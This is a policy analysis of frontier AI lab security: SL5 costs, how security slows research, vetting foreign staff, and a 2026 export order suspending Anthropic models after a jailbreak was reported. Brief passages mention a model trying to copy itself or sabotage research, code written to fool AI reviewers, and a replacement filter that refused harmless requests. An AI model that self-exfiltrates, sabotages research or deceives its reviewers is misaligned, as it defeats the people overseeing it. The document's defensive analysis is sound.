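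The estimates for Levels 1 and 2 leave out the cost of putting the protections in place. The department assumed that contractors had already paid for them, since their contracts had required the Level 2 protections by the end of 2017. Yet it acknowledged in the same document that contractors had not consistently put them in place. A lab that had never held a defense contract would have to add the cost of any protections it lacked.

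The official figures are also a poor guide for large companies. SecurityInfoWatch's *Department of Defense CMMC 2.0 final rule published* puts the cost of Level 2 with an outside assessment at only $105,000 to $118,000. Washington Technology's opinion piece *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) argues that the real gap between small and large firms is far wider, because the Defense Department's standard model ignores how complex a company's systems are and how much it has to fix.

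Even if Level 3 cost a frontier lab 100 times as much as a small contractor, the bill would be about $140 million a year, less than the reported cost of training Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra. Cost is therefore a weak argument against holding the largest labs to this standard. Security that could stop the most capable states would cost far more.

### The price of SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, estimated in an essay for the think tank IFP that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions in funding". He proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the national laboratories. The government would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones.

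This figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate for a whole construction program. It doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of buildings and chips the labs would need anyway. If a secure data center costs $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same size costs $25 billion, security adds only $5 billion.

$30 billion is a tenth of what the largest cloud companies together expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, according to Harris and Harris. It would be a much greater burden for a single lab. Ladish's rough guess of a third of an AI company's budget also implies a heavy burden.

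Higher costs can also slow research. If security made each unit of computing 20% more expensive, a lab with a fixed budget could buy about 17% less of it and would run fewer or smaller experiments, even if researchers never had to wait for approvals.

### What the SL5 draft standard demands

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed description of what SL5 would involve. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the main US government catalog of security measures, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, labs would be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft contains no budget and no estimate of how much SL5 would slow research.

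Every computer on the SL5 network, including researchers' terminals, would sit in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the standards for SCIFs. Red Zones would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Staff would enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Metal shielding would stop spies from reading the computers' radio emissions, and the racks that process the most sensitive models would have their own shielding that cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

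Staff would fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. Those with more sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and the people trusted with the weights would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people would have to approve any operation on the weights.

A lab could build much of this today, but some parts depend on technology that is missing or unproven:

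- **AI chips that protect themselves.** The draft requires chips that keep their memory secret from the computer they are attached to, encrypt the data they send each other and resist physical tampering. Current chips do only part of this. They also can't stop an attacker from stringing together permitted operations to leak data. Researchers have demonstrated a possible solution, but new chip features take years to develop and labs must ask for them before the manufacturer finishes the design.
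- **Reliable detection of poisoned data.** Since screening can't yet stop sophisticated attackers, Thiergart and colleagues would have labs fund research on the problem. They admit that a breakthrough may not come.
- **Secure long-distance links.** The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites. Its authors don't know whether that is enough against a state.

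A law that required all of this now would include some things that no lab can buy. According to the research training program MATS, the task force behind the draft is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs. These could show which security measures are effective and how they affect researchers' daily work.

### How security slows research

Waiting for approval is the simplest source of delay. Under strict security, a researcher may need permission to run an experiment, install a tool, move data or unlock an account after a false alarm. If an experiment takes eight hours and approval takes four, a team that needs each result before planning the next experiment will run a third fewer of them. Running several experiments at once reduces the loss.

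Isolated networks also cause delays. A researcher can't download a software package or a dataset on demand, because outside material first has to pass screening. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, the areas that hold the most sensitive models. Programmers usually change a line and run the code immediately to see the result, but in an enclave every correction would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run.

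Labs would lose some tools. The RAND framework for protecting training methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers from its fourth level upward. A frontier lab can reduce the loss by running its own model inside the network. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a whole codebase can reveal one team's secrets to another, so each team might need a separate assistant with access to less information.

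Walls between teams also stop colleagues from sharing results. A group of 200 researchers contains 19,900 pairs who could talk to each other. If the group is split into ten sealed teams of 20, only 1,900 pairs remain. Most of the lost conversations would have produced nothing, so research would slow by much less than 90%. But one team could unknowingly spend months on an idea that another had already found didn't work.

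Limits on AI agents may come to matter most, since labs increasingly use their own models to do research. An agent can write code all night, but this saves little time if a person has to approve each change the next morning. To avoid this delay, the SL5 draft would let models run experiments without full human review on confined machines outside the enclaves. Anything agents run inside the enclaves would still have to wait for approval. Agents could also speed up the reviews, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool an AI reviewer.

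### How much slower?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two of their five levels would barely affect daily work and that the third would bring noticeable constraints, similar to those at security-conscious defense contractors. The fourth and fifth would change how a lab operates. At the fifth, staff could not bypass a rule even to fix a system that was down.

These judgments come from a workshop with 20 participants and interviews with eight experts. The study lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, while most of the others worked in security. The participants probably knew less about what would delay experiments than about what would stop a spy.

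Thiergart's warning that government-style barriers between teams would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" is also an opinion, and Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown was an assumption. None of these people timed researchers doing the same work with and without the restrictions. Programmers on classified networks would be the closest comparison, but results from a project with a fixed specification might not apply to research in which the results of each experiment determine the next. Labs could get better evidence by giving matched teams the same tasks inside and outside the mock data centers.

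The slowdown could be smaller if, as Nevo told AI Frontiers, SL5 rules affected only small groups working directly on frontier models. But a small group can delay everyone else. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, including three months of work by such a group. If the rules double the length of that stage, development takes 15 months and the lab's pace falls by 20%, even though most staff work as before.

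The SL5 draft would also cover more people than Nevo suggests. It puts every terminal on the isolated network in a Red Zone, where anyone without the highest level of vetting needs a constant escort. Read literally, this would include many researchers who never touch the weights. This is a first draft, and a later version could give them an area with lighter rules.

### Why safety research may suffer most

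Researchers still have few general theories of how to make powerful AI safe. Much of their work consists of trying to make the strongest available model misbehave, then testing whether training or monitoring can prevent the misbehavior. They use the strongest model because a weaker one may not show the same problems. Many people therefore need to run unusual experiments on the model that security rules protect most tightly.

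The rules are often easier to work around in other AI research. A team can first try a new training method on small, less sensitive models, where a few test scores may be enough to show whether it helped. The team then needs the full-size model only for the methods that passed.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, would face the hardest limits. If a model produced two megabytes of internal data for every token, a study of one million tokens would generate two terabytes. Moving that data out of the enclave through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take 23 days. Researchers would have to analyze it inside, where they couldn't code interactively.

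Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to save capacity on that connection. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs that a model is deceiving its users or planning something its developers don't want, so the lab would have to put those researchers, or their monitoring software, inside the enclave.

Research would be even harder for outsiders. An academic who can now test a model over an ordinary internet connection would need vetting or an escort to study one on an isolated network. Academics could still test the lab's public models online, but not its most capable internal model.

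Security also contributes to safety. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, and notes that defenses against spies would help contain it. A lab could further reduce the harm to safety research by approving safety tools in advance and reserving time in the enclave for safety teams. If that time weren't reserved, a lab racing its competitors would be tempted to use it for the next product.

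### When a slower lab still comes out ahead

Whether the regime is worth a slowdown depends on how much of the lab's lead the regime saves. In an illustrative case, a lab is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, theft of its secrets would erase the lead, and policymakers care about the lead that remains after 12 months. Without the regime, the risk of theft in that time is 40%, so the expected lead is 60% of nine months, or 5.4 months.

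The regime cuts the risk to 10%, but research slows by a fraction s. Over 12 months the lab loses 12s months to a rival that keeps its pace. The expected lead becomes:

0.9 × (9 − 12s)

This equals 5.4 months when s is 0.25, so the regime is worthwhile as long as research slows by less than 25%. With Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown, the expected lead would be about seven months. With a 40% slowdown, it would be 3.8 months, and the lab would do better to accept the risk of theft.

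For a lead of L months, a horizon of H months, and a theft risk of p without the regime and q with it, the largest slowdown worth accepting is:

s* = (L / H) × (p − q) / (1 − q)

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Theft risk without the regime is 80% | 58% |
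| Theft risk without the regime is 15% | 4% |
| The regime cuts the risk only to 30% | 11% |
| The lead is three months | 8% |
| Theft halves the lead instead of erasing it | 12% |
| The regime slows research at once but protects only after six months | 14% |
| The horizon is two years, with the same risk each year | 21% |
| Secrecy also sets the rival back by two months | 42% |

If China has already penetrated every lab, as Harris and Harris claim, the estimate should use a high theft risk, and a severe slowdown could be acceptable if the regime would drive the spies out. But if no defense can seriously hinder the most capable states, the regime would cut the risk only a little, and even an 11% slowdown would be too much. Both could be true, and the case for the regime would then be weak even though the theft risk is high.

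The size of the lead matters as much. A lab three months ahead has only a small lead to protect and could lose all of it by slowing down. Theft may also do less damage than the example assumes if the thief lacks the computing power to use what it stole, or if the lab soon has a better model.

The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable. If a lead of less than eight months were useless, a slowdown of more than about 8% would leave the lab with no useful lead. With a smaller slowdown, the regime would raise the lab's chance of keeping a useful lead from 60% to 90%.

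A lab doesn't have to accept the whole slowdown now. Nevo argues in his IFP essay that developing security tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until a model becomes important enough. The lab or the government would spend the money early and delay the restrictions. If they delay too long, a spy could copy the secrets before the restrictions start.

### Slower progress as a benefit

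People who think AI is advancing too fast to be made safe would count the slowdown as a benefit. The usual reply is that slowing down helps only if rivals do too, which is similar to Anthropic's reason for loosening its promises.

The reply overstates the case when the slowdown is modest. Suppose the leading lab is 12 months of work away from a dangerous capability and its rival is nine months behind. If the leader slows by 25%, it reaches the capability after 16 months, and the rival reaches it after 21. The capability first arrives four months later than it would have, even though the rival never slowed. But the leader is then only five months ahead instead of nine, so it has less time to test the model before the rival has one too. If the leader slows by more than about 43%, the rival gets there first, and slowing further doesn't delay the capability any longer.

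Those four months may also be worth less than they seem. If the regime slows the lab's safety research by the same 25%, its safety teams get 12 months' worth of work done in 16 months, so they gain nothing from the delay. If safety research slows by 40%, they get less than ten months' worth done. Lawmakers and outside researchers would gain the full four months, as long as the regime didn't cut the researchers off from the models they study. If the main goal is slower progress, a direct limit on training larger models would make more sense than security rules, because it could let safety researchers work at full speed.

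## Foreign-born researchers and who may work on the models

If a lab adopted the clearance rules for classified work, many of its researchers could no longer work on its best models, because those rules exclude almost everyone who isn't a US citizen. Nobody outside the labs knows how many researchers would be excluded. The statistics cited in the debate mostly count people who were born or studied abroad, and many of them have since become citizens.

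### How much US labs depend on people from abroad

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in favor of screening foreign staff instead of excluding them, repeats the best-known figure, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. CSET listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two measures. The lists overlapped and yielded 217 people. At least 152 of them were born, went to high school or took a degree outside the United States, a definition that would include an American with a master's degree from Oxford.

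CSET had no reliable data on citizenship, but it thought most of the 152 had probably arrived before 2010, long enough ago for many to have naturalized. About 74% of the 217 worked mainly at universities during the period. The study shows how much people from abroad contribute to American AI research, but not what share of a frontier lab's staff would fail a citizenship requirement.

Just Security also reports that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers work at US institutions. Both numbers are probably wrong. They appear on a web page labeled version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a study that the think tank MacroPolo launched in 2020. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which sampled authors at the NeurIPS conference, put the share with a Chinese first degree at 47% in 2022,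 up from 29% in 2019. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, 38% in that edition was the share of top researchers *at US institutions* with a Chinese first degree, compared with 37% with an American one.

Version 3.0 also supposedly covers every author of 9,087 papers but counts only 4,622 people, although AI papers usually have several authors. It puts the share of China-educated researchers who work in China at 11%, down from 16% in 2019. The original data put that share at 37% in 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and 11% was the share of researchers of every origin who worked in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the share staying in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025.

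The 2022 figures are a safer guide, but they classify researchers' origin by the country of their first degree. A researcher who left Beijing at age ten and studied at Stanford therefore counts as American, while one who studied in Beijing and became a US citizen last year counts as Chinese.

No lab publishes the number of non-citizens on its staff, and Just Security confirms that company-level figures aren't public. There are only hints:

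- Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of its employees were not citizens, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).
- The government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, as Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports. That leaves out other visas and green cards, and may include people who have left.
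- Non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, so a lab that recruits new PhDs draws on a mostly foreign pool.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that Chinese nationals alone make up a tenth or more of the researchers at most US AI companies. Non-citizens are therefore probably a substantial part of the labs' research staff, but any more exact share, such as a fifth or a half, would be a guess.

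### What each rule would do to a researcher

Clearance rules and export rules differ on who may have access, but both give naturalized citizens the same formal status as citizens born in the United States. Clearance investigators will still look at relatives and contacts abroad.

| Researcher's status | Ordinary security clearance | Technology controlled under the EAR | Technical data controlled under ITAR |
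|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born abroad | Eligible, subject to investigation | No license needed | No license needed |
| Permanent resident | Not eligible | No license needed | No license needed |
| Visa holder from a partner country | Not eligible | License may be needed, but exceptions cover some technology | Approval usually needed |
| Visa holder from China | Not eligible | License often needed, with no comparable exception | Policy of denial |

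For most non-citizens, the wait for a clearance is mainly a wait for citizenship. In 2023 CSET put the wait for a common type of employment green card at about four years for a Chinese professional. Indian applicants whose cases officials reached in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. A permanent resident must then normally wait five years before applying for citizenship. At those rates, a Chinese researcher applying for a green card today would become eligible for a clearance in about nine years, and an Indian researcher in 16 or more. The background check comes after that and can take months or years.

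A deemed-export license is a smaller obstacle, because it covers only the controlled technology a person needs. Each application covers one employee and includes a résumé. Officials check it for signs that the person might pass the technology on, and they can approve the application on condition that the lab follows a technology control plan. Until they decide, the lab has to keep the employee away from the controlled work.

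In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped its plan to control the weights of advanced closed models, but export law can still apply to what a model writes. Just Security argues that some answers from a frontier model, such as detailed instructions for a weapon, are controlled technology. A foreign researcher who gets such an answer in San Francisco may have received an export, even if the model itself is not controlled.

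ITAR is the hardest rule for Chinese nationals without green cards, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses. A lab can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR or under the EAR, where a license is possible. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude these employees from tests designed to produce weapons information, though not from the model in general.

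### The proposal to bar foreign staff

In 2026 Trump administration officials floated a much broader rule that would have denied foreign employees of US labs any access to frontier models. Industry pushback kept it out of the president's June executive order, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. Later that month, a Commerce Department export order made Anthropic cut off its own foreign staff from two models for about two weeks.

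Whether a ban reached permanent residents would depend on whether officials borrowed the definition of "foreign" from export law or from the clearance rules.

The labs have defended their foreign staff in public. Mulligan said at a Capitol Hill event in April that they were a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. She said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Rahman reports that Anthropic, in an October filing before it listed its shares, warned investors that tighter immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled people.

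That same month the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged him with secretly installing a recording device in a company conference room, according to the Associated Press's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room, FBI and* (2026). Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire responded that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. OpenAI employees discussed whether the administration would now press the company to stop hiring foreigners. The Pentagon had already complained in court papers in March about Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China.

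### A control plan with graded vetting

Just Security's alternative is a technology control plan like those chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have used for decades. In such a plan, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. AI labs would have to change the information security part, because most companies log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. Labs would therefore log what employees type into internal models and what the models output.

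The plan would also vet people more thoroughly the more harm they could do, as the government does for its own jobs. Three hypothetical employees show how this could work.

The first is an Indian product engineer on a work visa, who builds the lab's phone app. The lab confirms her immigration status and checks her name against government lists of restricted people and organizations, which takes little time. Her account gives her access only to released models and the app's code, so she needs no license. A move to a more sensitive team would trigger a new review. These checks would be insufficient if the lab gave her an unreleased model as a coding assistant, because Just Security recommends a deeper review of anyone who queries one. A lab that uses its newest model for all its programming would have to vet most of its engineers at the second level or give them an older model.

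The second employee is a biologist who tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. His job is to draw out information that export law may control. Before he starts, the lab asks whether he regularly travels to countries of concern, has continuing contact with their agents, or has business or financial ties there. These questions come from an ITAR rule on "substantive contacts", which was written mainly for foreign companies with staff of several nationalities. The lab also logs his prompts and the model's answers.

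The rest depends on his status. If he is a British citizen on a visa, an exception may cover some of the technology. If he is a Chinese citizen without a green card, the lab applies for a license and keeps him off the controlled tests until the license arrives. The lab excludes him entirely from tests likely to produce ITAR data, but he could still study whether the model deceives its users. A researcher who tests the model's hacking skills would go through the same steps.

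The third employee could copy the raw weights because she maintains the servers that store them. She fills in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab assesses her answers against the government's clearance guidelines, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The checks continue for as long as she has access. If the lab also adopts the SL5 draft's two-person rule, a spy in her job would need an accomplice or a way around the rule.

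At this level, vetting can be stricter than a citizenship rule. A US citizen might fail because her parents live in Shanghai and depend on a state employer, while a Canadian with no such ties might pass. Such ties are a better measure of risk than citizenship, but vetting for them still affects immigrants most, because they are more likely to have family abroad. If reviewers treated every relative in China as disqualifying, the plan would become a ban based on origin.

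### The obstacle in California law

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

That may be harmless for the product engineer, whose checks are routine, but it is a serious problem for the person with access to the weights. A report on her foreign ties might reveal how investigators spotted a front company or which contact drew their attention. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

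Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs only.

Either change would remove an important protection for the people being checked. Researchers can't correct a report they aren't allowed to see, and a false suspicion could end a career. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed on further investigation. A lab or agency that withholds a report could at least tell the candidate the general reason for a refusal and let someone who wasn't involved in the original decision hear an appeal.

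### The case for a citizenship rule

Supporters of a citizenship rule point out that spies have repeatedly worked inside American technology companies. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, is one example from an AI company, although the espionage counts against him did not stand. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he took bribes to pass on users' private data (Straight Arrow News, *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*).

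A foreign government can also pressure an employee who has no wish to spy. It can threaten relatives at home, offer them jobs and money, or refuse to let the employee leave after a visit. China has become more willing to restrict the movements of AI specialists. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported travel limits on researchers, founders and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Those limits apply to people who work in China, but a researcher from a US lab who visits his parents there would also have reason to worry about being kept from leaving.

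Citizenship is also easy to check, and a passport is hard to dispute. Vetting relies partly on what candidates say about themselves, and a trained spy will leave out the important contacts. Even the government's own vetting failed to stop Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who both held high clearances and spied for Moscow for years.

But Ames and Hanssen were American citizens, and so is Abouammo, so a citizenship rule would have let all three through. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had a green card. A clearance rule would therefore have kept him off protected work, but a ban based on export law's definition of a foreign person would not have.

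A review of his contacts might have raised questions. Dwoskin and colleagues report that he worked part-time for a venture capital fund focused on the Middle East, and he said on a podcast that he belonged to a group advising Saudi organizations. Neither is a crime, and many innocent immigrants have similar ties. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* says investigators were considering economic espionage charges in late October, but nobody had charged him with spying when he was arrested.

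Restricting his access to models would not have been enough. A recorder in a conference room picks up what other people say, including people who have passed much stricter checks. To stop that, a lab needs to control who enters its meeting rooms and search the rooms for devices.

US employment law also limits a lab's ability to hire only citizens. Employers generally may not turn down permanent residents in favor of citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that adopted Luckey's advice voluntarily could therefore face a discrimination claim, but one following a federal security rule would have a defense.

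### Leaks prevented and talent lost

Whether a citizenship rule prevents many leaks depends on how many people have access in the first place. Suppose that in a given year one in 500 non-citizens with access to a secret would pass it to a foreign state, and one in 2,000 citizens would. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is:

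| Who has access | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people, including 400 non-citizens | 67% |
| 1,000 people, all citizens | 39% |
| 50 people, including 20 non-citizens | 5.4% |
| 50 people, all citizens | 2.5% |

Replacing 400 non-citizens with citizens reduces risk much less than cutting the group to 50. In the smaller group, a citizenship rule still halves the remaining risk, and only 20 people have to move to other work. If citizens and non-citizens were equally likely to leak, the rule would not reduce risk at either size.

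How much the United States would lose from a broad ban depends on where the excluded researchers go. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the contest for AI talent largely zero-sum, because every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. That reasoning overstates the loss from a ban, because a researcher who can't work on frontier models might join an American university, build products at the same company or move to London.

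So far, few established Chinese-origin researchers have moved back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, while ten had left for China and three for other countries. Those 87 stayed through years of visa trouble and suspicion, but they could still do frontier research, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would do under a ban.

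Of the ten who returned, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then started Moonshot AI, which US agencies now accuse of copying Claude. A few such people could help a rival more than dozens of average engineers.

A ban could even cause leaks. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab after three years still knows its training methods. H-1B workers who lose their jobs can stay in the country for 60 days while they look for another, and Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending that period. Someone who has to leave the country quickly and feels unfairly treated is a good target for a Chinese recruiter.

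The United States would also lose researchers who would otherwise have come. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers already choose to stay in China, where they can now do frontier work in their own language. Other countries are also competing for researchers. Kraus points to a new Chinese visa for young scientists and engineers and a £54 million British recruitment fund. He adds that China is already close behind, which limits what it could gain by copying American methods. That argument would be much weaker if one US lab made a breakthrough that nobody else understood.

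In the earlier example, a lab is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and a 40% risk of theft reduces its expected lead to 5.4 months. Suppose a ban on foreign staff cuts the risk to 30%, but also slows the lab's research by 15% and sends the rival enough talent to gain one month. The ban would then shorten the expected lead to 4.3 months. Graded vetting that cut the risk only to 35%, but slowed research by just 2%, would raise the expected lead from 5.4 to 5.7 months.

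The ban does better if foreign insiders are the main danger. If it cut the risk of theft to 10%, the lead would be 5.6 months, about the same as with the weaker vetting. But a ban can't stop hackers, recruited citizens or spies at suppliers, so a reduction that large seems unlikely.

A narrow citizenship rule is easier to defend for raw weights than for training methods. Few people need to be able to copy the weights, and a lab might fill those jobs with citizens without slowing its research much. Hundreds of researchers may need to know a training method, so a citizenship rule for methods would cover far more possible leakers but also exclude far more of the people who invent the methods.

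## Foreign offices, data centers and customers

Rules about foreigners affect more than a lab's staff in San Francisco, because the leading labs employ researchers in several countries, plan data centers abroad and sell to customers almost everywhere. In June 2026 the US government tried to stop foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models, and the company ended up switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

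### Where the labs work

Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, but its headquarters are in London. A US facility clearance requires a company to operate on US territory, so the London office could not get one. Many of its researchers are also presumably foreign persons under export law. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but also employ researchers in London and Zurich.

Data centers abroad matter because any data center that runs a model for customers normally holds a copy of the model's weights. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. It reportedly paused another project in Britain in 2026 because of regulatory uncertainty and high energy costs (Birchall 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

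Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. By June 2026 the company reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. The labs don't disclose their full customer data, as the British defense think tank RUSI points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, so outsiders can't compare them properly.

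### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, effective immediately, to get a license before sending either model to any other country or releasing it to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access.

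Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic said the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

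The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. When it repeated the exploit test on other models, all of them could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from China made little difference, at least in the case that prompted the order, because China already had a model that could write the code.

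Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Some observers suspected a political motive because Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it.

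### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a license. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to HSF Kramer (2026), it had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

The legal basis for the license requirement was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military intelligence uses and users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign persons from every country. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

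It is also unclear whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export, since that person never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

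The government's best reply is that a foreign company can use its access for distillation, which does transfer some of the technology. Some answers may also be controlled technology themselves. Rozenshtein notes that this second possibility would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

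Model weights fit export law much better, because they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. But it would affect the company's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model.

### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. His department had weighed "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong people, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. For the next four days, foreign employees at approved companies could use Mythos 5, but the public could not use Fable 5.

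The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for its international partners when it announced the change.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Its published commitments did not require it to check customers' nationality. Just Security notes that the settlement covered only these two models, so the department could issue a similar order against any lab's next model.

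### Allies and customers react

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission was angrier, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that measures against serious risks should not discriminate against trusted partners, and that Europe was as trusted a partner as the United States could find (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

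The order also interrupted defensive work. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. Some allies had expected to use its successor in the same way. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

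Many Europeans described the order as a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, sees a security problem that governments handled badly or perhaps legitimately, not a deliberate move against Europe. American users lost access too, which supports his view. But a European hospital or bank that builds its work around an American model risks losing access whatever Washington's motives are.

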